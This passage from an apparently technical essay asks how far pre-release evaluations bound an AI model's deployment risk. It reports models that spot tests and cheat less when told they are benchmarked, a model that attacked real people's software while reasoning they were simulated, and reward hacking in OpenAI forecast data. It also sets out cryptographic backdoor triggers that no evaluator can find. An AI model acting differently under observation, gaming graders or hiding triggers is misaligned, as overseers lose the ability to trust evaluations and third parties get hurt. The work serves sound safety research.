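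A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Williams and colleagues also counted how often GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the alignment evaluations and in 0.018% of production traffic. Even in tests, this rate is far below the detection rate. Either the model rarely considers whether it is being tested, or it doesn't always write the thought down.

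### What models do when they suspect a test

A model resembles the hypothetical one only if its behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test. Several experiments have looked for this by changing what a model believes and observing its behaviour. Their results conflict, including on whether tests make models look better or worse than they are.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, several of which related to fake or suspicious content. With some of these suppressed, the model was less likely to mention being tested and more likely to misbehave. This fits the idea that suspecting a test had reduced its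 misbehaviour, although suppressing the features could also have disturbed the model in other ways.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in a honeypot that tempts them to cheat on a task. Adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." to the start of the prompt cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one honeypot for this comparison and calls the results very tentative.

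The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated on peralice's own honeypots about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task whose grader had exploitable flaws and which nobody had built as a honeypot. If P consists of honeypots and the model has become good at spotting them, a low R_P may reflect that skill more than general honesty.

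Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They studied long tasks at OpenAI in which an AI agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable production situations. An evaluator who estimated R_Q directly from these test results would have been too pessimistic.

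The next experiment varied what the agent knew about the test. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, while telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate substantially. The models with the largest gaps between evaluation and production were also the ones that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. These models may therefore have failed because they misread the test, for instance by mistaking a test of caution for a test of persistence.

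This may also explain why peralice's sentence had such an effect. In it, peralice tells the model that the benchmark measures behaviour, which nearly names the purpose. Saying only that the task is a test might have had less effect. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so the difference could have other causes.

OpenAI's researchers had already seen that a model can reason more about being tested without behaving better. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines part of the training that made OpenAI's model o3 more capable, before any safety training. The share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Earlier experiments had found that this reasoning causally affected how often o3 misbehaved. Metagaming is a broader category that covers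 any reasoning about graders or oversight that are not part of the scenario. It also became more common, but in many of the alignment tests the rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose. A model that reasons about what the grader wants may conclude that the grader wants the task done by any means.

A model can also use its suspicion that it is being tested as an excuse for harm. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It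 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

A model that did harm only in conversations it classified as tests would do badly in evaluations. Discounting its failures would be a mistake, because models also misclassify some real use as tests. If it classified conversations as the GPT-5.2 detector did, it would do harm in the 5.38% of production conversations that the detector labelled as evaluations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

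To calculate a bound, an evaluator needs to know how much test awareness changes a model's behavior, and developers rarely report this. cheema criticizes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for this omission. Anthropic had a judge score transcripts of automated audits from 1 to 10, based on readings of the model's internal states. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43% of the transcripts scored in this range, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema argues that the card gives almost no indication of whether these choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

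Without that information, only a weak bound is possible. Suppose that such an audit finds harm in 0.1% of transcripts and that the judge is right about every transcript. In 57% of the transcripts, the model would have acted the same way if it had not suspected a test. In the other 43%, it might have done anything. If the model had believed the same prompts were real, its failure rate could therefore have been as high as 43.1%. An experiment that removed the model's awareness of being tested and counted the failures again would replace this worst case with a measurement.

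Measuring awareness may also become harder. When OpenAI's researchers tested whether o3 would falsify a log under pressure, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in the capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. Many monitors and most counts of evaluation awareness are based on a model's written reasoning.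 If models write down less of what drives their choices, these counts will fall even if awareness does not.

### Two models with the same test results

The same detection problem arises in Srivastava's comparison of safe and unsafe models that differ only on trigger inputs. A detector that labels only the triggers as "deployment" has a false-alarm rate equal to their share of test inputs, t_P, and power equal to their share of deployment inputs, t_Q. The Neyman–Pearson lemma therefore limits how far apart t_P and t_Q can be. If the test and deployment distributions are bell curves one standard deviation apart, triggers that make up 0.1% of test inputs can make up at most 1.8% of deployment inputs. For the same triggers to make up half of deployment inputs, the curves would have to be about 3.1 standard deviations apart.

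Srivastava proves his lower limit on the expected error, (t_Q · L / 4) · (1 − t_P)^m, in four steps. L is again the difference in the chance of harm between triggers and other inputs.

1. On a single test prompt, the two models can produce different results only if the prompt is a trigger. The total variation distance between their results is therefore at most t_P.
2. With m independent prompts, the chance that none is a trigger is (1 − t_P)^m, and the two records then look the same. The total variation distance between the full records is at most 1 − (1 − t_P)^m.
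3. Suppose that the tested model is equally likely to be either one. Anyone who guesses which it is from the record is wrong with a probability of at least ½ · (1 − t_P)^m.
4. The two deployment rates differ by at least t_Q · L. An estimate that lies closer to the wrong rate is off by at least half of this difference. Multiplying that by the probability in step 3 gives the formula.

The result is a lower bound on the average error over the two models, so the error for at least one of them is at least that large. The table gives values for triggers that always cause harm, occur in 0.1% of test prompts and make up half of deployment inputs.

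| Random test prompts (m) | Chance that none is a trigger | Expected error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 11.3 points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 4.6 points |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0006 points |

The evaluator knows very little after 100 prompts. With 3,000, the limit looks harmless, but it is an average over very different outcomes. In 95% of tests of the unsafe model, at least one trigger appears and reveals that the model is unsafe. In the other 5%, no trigger appears, and an evaluator who takes that result at face value estimates R_Q as zero when it is 50%.

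That 5% is the same as the confidence bound's risk of error. If the safe model never causes harm, the unsafe one has an evaluation rate of exactly 0.1%. After 3,000 clean prompts, the upper bound on R_P is 0.0998%, just low enough to exclude the unsafe model, so δ(ε) for this pair drops to zero. After 2,994 clean prompts, δ(ε) would still have been 50%. Such a sharp drop depends on knowing t_P, which nobody knows in practice. If H also contained a model whose triggers were half as common in the test, δ(ε) would stay at 50% until about 6,000 clean prompts.

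The argument applies only to prompts drawn at random from P. If an evaluator adds prompts that resemble real use, t_P rises, and the limit falls quickly. For the hypothetical model that fails when a detector outputs "production", moving from conventional evaluations to simulated deployments raises t_P from at most 1.1% to at least 86%.

### Chosen prompts and secret keys

For an evaluator who adapts each of up to m prompts to earlier answers, Srivastava's much lower limit on the worst-case expected error is

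(t_P · L / 4) · (1 − m · t_P).

With t_P = 0.1%, L = 1 and 100 prompts, this limit is 0.02 percentage points, about 1/500 of the limit for random prompts. With 1,000 or more prompts, the formula gives nothing.

The proof scatters the triggers with a hash function, whose outputs look random and are required to be independent on any m inputs. Earlier answers then reveal nothing about where the next trigger lies, so each prompt has the same chance t_P of being one, however cleverly the evaluator chooses it. These triggers are just as rare in deployment as in testing, which is why the formula contains t_P in place of t_Q. Failures that produce a large gap, however, such as those on tool tasks or on snowy roads, have a pattern that a thoughtful evaluator can look for.

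Srivastava uses cryptography to create a large gap that no evaluator can find. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute, but only someone with a secret key, the trapdoor, can find an input that gives a particular output. Each prompt in his construction has two parts, x and π, and the unsafe model misbehaves only if f(π) = x. The evaluator tests random pairs of n-bit values, which match with a probability of one in 2^n. In deployment, someone with the trapdoor computes a matching π for every x, so every input is a trigger and t_Q is 1. No evaluator with a realistic amount of computing can then do noticeably better than guessing whether the model is safe.

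The result depends on several assumptions. Trapdoor one-way functions must exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The evaluator must be limited to sending prompts and reading answers. Most importantly, the evaluator must be unable to compute f, even in the easy direction, so that the model in effect contains a secret test that nobody outside can run. Srivastava points out that an evaluator who could compute f could pick any π, compute f(π) and have a working trigger.

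A password example makes a similar point without the mathematics. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains a particular 20-digit number. An evaluator who tried random numbers would almost certainly miss it, but the model is dangerous in ordinary use only if somebody puts the number into users' prompts. The gap in the theorem is large because the deployment side has knowledge that the evaluator lacks. That is a realistic concern if an insider or an attacker has planted a backdoor, but much less so if the model learned the bad behavior in training, because ordinary users have no secret key to send.

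A model that distinguishes tests by their format falls in between. Its trigger is the absence of exam-style cues, so real users set it off without coordinating. But an evaluator can also set it off by copying how users write. The cryptographic barrier would apply only if real use carried a mark that the evaluator could neither see nor copy, such as a signed message from a company's live systems.

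### Reading the model's internal states

In Srivastava's last theorem, the evaluator can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to judge whether an input has set off the trigger. The probe's quality g is the share of triggering inputs that it flags plus the share of other inputs that it passes, minus one, so g is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for random guessing. Srivastava concludes that the evaluator can estimate R_Q to within an error e from a number of samples proportional to 1/(g² · e²), however rare triggering inputs are in testing.

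The theorem requires random samples from deployment, which the other evaluators in Srivastava's paper do not have. An evaluator with such samples does not need a probe, because they can run the model on the samples and count the harmful outputs. About 18,400 samples are enough to estimate R_Q to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For a probe with g = 0.8, his formula requires about 1.5 million samples from deployment and as many from the evaluation. So the deployment data remove the barrier, and the theorem does not show that looking inside the model can replace those data.

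The proof also contains a mistake in how it corrects the measured harm rate on flagged inputs for the probe's errors, because it leaves out how many inputs the probe flags. Suppose triggers make up 10% of deployment inputs and always cause harm, other inputs never do, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both. The corrected estimate of the harm rate on triggers then averages 56% instead of 100%. The exact number of samples in the theorem is therefore unreliable. The correction for the share of triggers is sound and gives the right value of 10% in this example.

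A probe could still be useful before release if it revealed that a model has a trigger. But to rely on a negative result, the evaluator has to know how often the probe flags real triggers. Measuring that rate requires inputs known to set off the trigger, and if the trigger is real use, those inputs come from deployment. Evaluators can plant artificial triggers in a copy of the model and test the probe on those, but then they have to assume that natural triggers have similar internal representations.

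### From possible models to actual ones

All of these theorems show that some model with the stated properties could exist. Srivastava lists this among the limitations and writes that his bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Such a proof refutes the claim that a clean black-box test guarantees safety for every possible model, but it does not establish how likely the model under test is to have these properties.

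The measured cases so far look milder than Srivastava's construction. In peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the added sentence and in 7% with it. If we treat the missing sentence as the trigger, L is 0.27 rather than 1, and the model sometimes cheats even without the trigger. An evaluator who tested it only with the sentence would have seen some cheating but underestimated the rate without the sentence by a factor of about five. Srivastava's proof requires a safe model that gives the same results on every non-trigger input, so the test would have to compare Fable 5.2 with a model that also cheats 7% of the time.

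Rarer and more serious harms might follow a different pattern. A test can find many failures when the rate is 7%, but a model that fails in 0.02% of tests and 0.1% of real use, the same factor of five, would usually get through 3,000 prompts without a failure. To rule out such a model, an evaluator needs a bound on how much its behaviour can change between P and Q. The experiments on awareness provide a few measured effects on which to base that bound, but these come from particular models and differ in sign and size.

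## Whether the modulus can be estimated from data

An evaluator would rather measure how much a model's behaviour can change between P and Q than assume it. Hanneke and Kpotufe write that the modulus, in its strong form, is unknown in advance and "impractical to estimate". One reason is that δ(ε) depends on the worst model in H, while data come only from models that somebody has run.

### What each kind of data identifies

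Evaluation results measure R_P(h) but provide no information about Q. After a clean run of 3,000 prompts, no analysis of the results can distinguish a Q identical to P, where δ(ε) = ε, from a Q made up entirely of inputs missing from the test, where δ(ε) is 100% if any pattern of failures is possible.

Unlabelled deployment inputs are samples from Q without a record of whether the output was harmful. If the shift is purely covariate and any pattern of failures is possible, P and Q determine δ(ε) through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so an unlimited supply of these inputs would identify it. With language models, the evaluator can often do better by running the new model on the inputs and grading its replies, as Williams and colleagues do with conversations from an earlier model. This estimates R_Q(h) directly, without δ(ε), but only if the harm is visible in the reply and the evaluator can recreate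 the model's environment. The evaluator cannot tell from a regenerated reply whether a patient would have followed its advice, or what a live system would have returned to a tool call.

Labelled deployment cases bound R_Q(h) for the tested model h, and this bound supplies the first argument of the strong modulus δ(ε1, ε2). The cases constrain δ(ε) much less. If h is in H and R_P(h) is at most ε, then δ(ε) is at least R_Q(h), but another model in H that meets the same condition may have a much higher R_Q.

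Records of earlier models add more pairs of rates, but the highest deployment rate among them is still a lower bound on δ(ε). To draw a conclusion about the next model, the evaluator has to assume that it resembles the earlier ones. Suppose the new model and k earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The chance that the new model has a higher ratio of deployment failures to evaluation failures than all the others is then at most 1/(k + 1). Given exact rates for 19 earlier models, the evaluator could use the highest past ratio as an upper bound on the new model's ratio with 95% confidence. With four, the number of deployments that Williams and colleagues analysed, the confidence is only 80%. Exchangeability fails if the developer has changed its training, for instance by adding scenarios that resemble the test. Fitting a curve through the earlier pairs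 relies on a similar assumption.

### What a failed discriminator shows

With samples from both P and Q, an evaluator can train a discriminator to tell them apart and use its accuracy to measure the distance between them. If half the inputs come from each distribution and the discriminator is right a share a of the time, then

TV ≥ 2a − 1.

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. A discriminator gives the difference for only one set, so its result is a lower bound on TV. GPT-5.2's near-perfect detection of conventional evaluations therefore proves that they are far from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. But the guarantee δ(ε) ≤ ε + TV needs an upper bound on TV, which would require proving that no discriminator could do better.

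Williams and colleagues ran a test of this kind on simulated software tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each task, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 then saw the start of the task and two versions of the last turn in random order, and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the tool simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

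The discriminator was thus right 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. One discriminator's failure does not show that the two distributions match. They almost certainly differed, because GPT-5.4 wrote the real turns and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones. Williams and colleagues had also tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool the discriminator, although they strengthened the discriminator in turn.

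Because the discriminator compares two versions at once, the formula changes slightly. Ignoring sampling error, an accuracy of 88.4% implies a TV of at least 52%, and an accuracy of 50.5% implies a TV of at least 0.5%. Neither score gives an upper bound below 100%, so even the 50.5% score does not rule out a large TV.

Even if no better discriminator existed, the remaining gap could matter. Suppose that 1% of real turns contain a kind of tool response that the simulator never produces. The best discriminator identifies those turns and guesses on the rest, so it is right 50.5% of the time. A model that does harm exactly when it receives such a response would never fail in simulation but would fail on 1% of real turns, which is ten times the bound on the evaluation rate after 3,000 clean prompts. Distinguishing 50.5% accuracy from 50% with the usual 95% margin would also take about 38,000 comparisons.

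### Estimating distances over long texts

Distances are easy to estimate over a few broad categories, because the evaluator can count how often each one occurs. But this ignores differences within each category, so the distance between the category shares is again only a lower bound on the full TV. Density ratios can be hard to estimate even over categories. If a category makes up 20% of real use but appears in none of 3,000 random test prompts, its share of P could be anything from zero to 0.1%, so the density ratio could be anything from 200 to infinity.

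For individual texts, the usual method is to train a classifier to estimate the probability s that a text comes from Q, then convert s into the ratio s/(1 − s). The conversion is exact if the classifier's probabilities are correct. These probabilities are least reliable for texts that are rare in the test, because the classifier has the fewest examples of them, and these texts determine the highest ratio.

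Without assumptions about how texts relate to one another, no method can avoid this problem. Suppose there are N equally likely texts. In one case, P and Q both cover all N, so TV is 0. In the other, P covers a random half and Q covers the other half, so TV is 1. Until a text repeats, the evaluator sees a random list of different texts in both cases and can't tell them apart. Repeats become likely only when the number of samples approaches √N. For messages of 20 words with 1,000 options for each word, N is 10^60 and √N is 10^30. Real messages are not equally likely, and short ones such as greetings recur, but long prompts almost never do.

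Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit of this kind for learning. The total number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, this holds even when no set of inputs is more than twice as likely in use as in testing, the classifiers in H detect no difference between the two distributions, and one classifier in H makes no errors in use.

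A simple example meets all these conditions. Half the texts in the test are harmful, the texts in deployment are either all harmful or all harmless, and H contains only "block everything" and "block nothing". One of these filters is perfect in deployment, but a learner with no other information about the texts cannot identify it until some text from deployment also appears among the labelled ones. Ben-David and Urner show, however, that in some settings most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often much cheaper than labels.

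### The same inputs with different harm

Even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, an evaluator learns only the input distributions P(x) and Q(x). A conditional shift changes the probability of harm for a given x, so the evaluator cannot detect it from unlabelled inputs.

*Available Guardrails* compared the two kinds of change in systems that sort users' requests by intent and decline to answer when they are unsure. The target was 90% precision, meaning that at most 10% of the answers given are wrong. In one experiment, the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data with the exact ratios raised precision to 93.5%, although the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When a classifier had to estimate the ratios, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but errors in the estimates reduced precision to 86.7%, so the 90% guarantee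 no longer held.

In the other experiment, the requests stayed the same but some of the system's confident, correct answers became errors. Reweighting can't help when the requests haven't changed, so the system needs new labels. New labels still worked after a 5% shift, but after a 10% shift no run could certify any answers. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

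Making test inputs look more like real ones does not solve this either. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show by counterexample that a classifier can fail to transfer even if it makes few errors on the source data and uses only features that have the same distribution in the source and target data. It fails because of conditional shift. A message filter could ignore every cue that separates test messages from real ones and still fail on the slang phrase from the earlier example.

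Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, worked out which assumptions a learner needs if it has labelled data from P but only unlabelled data from Q. They considered three: the input distributions are similar, some classifier in H has a low error rate on both P and Q, and the shift is purely covariate. If either of the first two is missing, no learning algorithm can guarantee a low error rate on Q from the other two alone.

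The covariate shift assumption helps little on its own. Suppose a filter blocks messages above some danger score, and every score in the test ends in an even digit while every score in real use ends in an odd one. If the two sets of scores are spread over the same range, any threshold filter blocks nearly the same fraction of each. Suppose also that every even score belongs to a harmful message and every odd score to a harmless one. The shift is covariate, because each score has the same label everywhere. Yet a filter that blocks everything is always right in the test and always wrong in use. Ruling out such cases requires the further assumption that some filter in H does well in both places, so that the joint error λ is low.

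Ben David and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs of tasks that look identical in the learner's data, reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

A recent estimator shows how much an evaluator has to assume to get a number from such data. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a fixed model's error rate in a new population when the old data have labels for only some cases. In a hospital, for instance, doctors learn the outcome only for patients whom they decided to test. Safety data have the same gap if reviewers read only the conversations that users report. Write π(x) for the chance that case x gets a label. One form of their result, in terms of harm, is

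R_Q(h) = average over cases from P of [Q(x)/P(x)] · [labelled/π(x)] · harm,

where "labelled" is 1 for a case with a label and 0 otherwise. If cases of some type get a label one time in ten, each labelled one counts ten times. If they are also twice as common in use as in testing, it counts twenty times. Ulichney and Coston's estimator adds a correction that makes it less sensitive to errors in the estimated weights. In experiments with health records, it tracked the true error rate better than methods that handle only one of the two problems.

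The formula requires four assumptions:

1. Among cases with the same x, whether a case gets a label is unrelated to whether it was harmful.
2. The chance of harm given x is the same in testing and use.
3. Every kind of case has some chance of getting a label.
4. The density ratio has a finite upper limit.

Ulichney and Coston note that an evaluator can't test the first two assumptions directly from the observed data. The first fails if users are more likely to report harmful conversations for reasons the log doesn't record, and the second rules out conditional shift. All four assumptions together identify R_Q(h), so an evaluator who accepts them doesn't need the modulus.

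### Searching for the worst case

Another approach is to restrict H and then look for its worst member. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do this for image classifiers, using labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′),

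which is how much more often the two disagree in use than in testing. If h′ always gives the true label, every disagreement is an error by h, so R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + Δ(h, h′). The true labels in deployment are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace them with the most damaging alternative they can find:

1. Take the tested classifier's internal features, or just its final scores for each class (the logits), and leave them fixed.
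2. Train a simple linear classifier on them, the critic, to agree with h on inputs from P and disagree with h on inputs from Q.
3. Measure Δ(h, critic) on inputs kept out of the training.
4. Add the observed error rate of h and a margin for sampling error.

If the critic can't disagree with h in use without also disagreeing in testing, no simple rule that fits the test labels would make h much worse in use. With n_P and n_Q inputs and an allowed chance of error α, the bound is

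R_Q(h) ≤ observed R_P(h) + observed Δ(h, critic) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) · ln(1/α) / (2 · n_P · n_Q)).

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the bound held every time when based on features and 98.9% of the time when based on logits. Four earlier methods, which were designed to estimate the error accurately rather than bound it, gave values at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. The bounds were loose, differing from the true error rate by an average of 15 percentage points with logits and 28 with features.

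This bound is far too loose for rare harms. With 3,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the sampling margin alone is 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 7.5 million inputs from each. A formula better suited to rare events could shrink the margin, but the method would still rest on its central assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels.

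Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that this assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. To verify it for a new shift, an evaluator would need the deployment labels that the method is supposed to replace. Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the true labels to make h look bad, and by citing earlier experiments which suggest that simple rules on a network's features can stay accurate under large shifts. This defence is plausible for photographs, but less so for a language model that can recognise tests, because its failures may depend on the same difference between P and Q that worries the evaluator.

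They also predicted that the assumption would often fail for networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which penalises a network if a discriminator can tell P from Q by its features. A critic with a high discrepancy Δ can tell them apart with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2, so this training hides the critics that the method is looking for. For such networks, the bound based on logits held only 75% of the time. Tuning a tool simulator until a discriminator fails carries a similar risk, because it may remove the signs of a difference that the discriminator relies on without removing the difference.

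The search can also miss the highest discrepancy, which makes the bound too tight and means it may be false. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with three or more classes, this can happen even with unlimited data if the critic is trained with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss function. Training the critic with their own loss function gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With two classes, such as harmful and harmless, the two loss functions are equivalent, so this flaw doesn't affect a yes-or-no harm label. But in their replication, the bounds from both loss functions failed more often than promised when the allowed chance of error was small, as it would need to be for a safety guarantee.

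### Tests that can refuse to certify

A search for the worst member of a class gives a lower bound on how bad it can be. For some simple classes, there are tests that cover every member at once and so give an upper bound. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define an algorithm that receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. The algorithm must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

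- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate under Q is at most a chosen ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it accepts.

Soundness must hold for every Q, which is possible because the algorithm may return no answer. It may do so even when the shift would have been harmless.

One of their tests compares moments, which are averages of products of input features. It rejects if any moment up to a certain order differs noticeably between P and Q. Suppose each rule in H lies between two polynomials that almost coincide under P. The squared gap between the polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the gap is also small under Q, and a rule in H learned from P remains accurate there even if P and Q differ in other ways.

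The test works for classes such as small decision trees and halfspaces (rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold), provided that P has a known, convenient form, such as a bell curve in every direction. The basic version also requires a single rule in H to label correctly under both P and Q, which excludes conditional shift. Without that condition, the guarantee gets worse by an amount proportional to λ, and finding λ requires deployment labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this type can avoid a term of order λ.

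Computing time is another obstacle. For general halfspaces that fit the labels imperfectly, the running time is roughly the number of features raised to the power 1/ε², so for ε = 0.1% the exponent is about a million. For some richer classes, Klivans and colleagues show that any such algorithm needs time exponential in the number of features, even though ordinary learning without a shift is faster.

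*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the idea to neural networks with any fixed number of layers, under conditions on P. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a test that either detects a difference between P and Q or certifies that the discrepancy between h and every critic in a given class is small. The certificate gives a proven upper limit on the same quantity that Rosenfeld and Garg search for. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) studies the underlying problem of comparing distributions only by what a limited class of discriminators can detect. An evaluator of a large language model could use such a certificate only after showing that the model's failures follow a pattern in the class it covers, and the existing classes are far simpler than the model.

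### Adapting to an unknown modulus

Although Hanneke and Kpotufe consider the modulus impractical to estimate, they prove that a learner can benefit from it without knowing it. The learner needs labelled data from both P and Q, and from each dataset it builds a confidence set of predictors that the data do not rule out. With high probability, this set contains every predictor with very low excess risk and none with excess risk above a limit, ε_P for the evaluation data and ε_Q for the deployment data. In classification, a simple confidence set consists of all predictors whose observed error rate is close to the lowest observed.

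If the two sets overlap, the learner returns any predictor that is in both. If they don't, it returns the one with the best evaluation results among those that the deployment data don't rule out. A predictor in both sets has an excess risk of at most ε_P in evaluation and ε_Q in deployment. By the definition of the strong modulus, its excess risk in deployment is at most δ(ε_Q, ε_P), and the learner doesn't need to calculate this bound.

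Simpler ways of combining the data can fail. Suppose the correct labels in deployment are the opposite of those in evaluation. A learner that pools the two datasets will fit the larger one, so if there is more evaluation data than deployment data, its predictions in deployment will always be wrong. A learner could instead train one predictor on each dataset and use further deployment data to choose between them. This avoids the reversal, but when the two predictors perform similarly, a learner with a small deployment sample may choose the worse one, however much evaluation data it has.

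The five-model example shows why adaptation does not give a decision-maker a number to cite. The evaluation rules out model E, and a modest deployment sample rules out D. A learner that picks any of A, B and C gets a deployment rate of at most 0.4%. But that figure comes from the table of true rates. Without the table, the evaluator can state only a bound of 5%, because the deployment data exclude only rates above that. The evaluation has improved the choice of model without lowering the bound. Before release, there are no labelled cases from Q, so the evaluator can't state even the 5% bound.

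## What paired evaluation and deployment measurements show

Once a model is in use, its developer can measure the deployment rate and compare it with the pre-release rate. Such pairs show how far apart the two rates have been in practice, though they cannot determine δ(ε). Williams and colleagues published an unusually large set of these pairs. They forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then counted how often they did.

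### Simulating a deployment

Their method, deployment simulation, uses real conversations in place of a test suite.

1. Pick user messages at random from a recent model's conversations. Keep everything up to and including each message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
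4. Fix the graders' instructions and count the replies they flag in each category. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

Here P consists of old prefixes in a simulated environment, and Q consists of the new model's own conversations on the live system. Using the count as a forecast assumes that R_P(h) and R_Q(h) are equal.

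The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. It has forecasts for three releases, but none for GPT-5, the first of the series. Each forecast covers the same 20 categories, which range from harassment and self-harm to inventing the results of a tool call.

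Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. These later forecasts are the main ones for GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

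The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
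| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. Across all 20 categories, the median error was a factor of about 1.5. Fifteen forecasts were within a factor of two, and the other five were all too low. The observed rate exceeded the forecast in 12 categories, so the forecasts would have failed as upper bounds in most categories.

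Over the 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because the most common categories are more than 100 times as frequent as the rarest, and the categories keep roughly the same order from release to release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for a guess that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

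Beating that "no change" guess was the main preregistered hypothesis, and the results did not support it. The registered score for a forecast p, when graders flag K of N replies, is

−(1/N) · [K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)],

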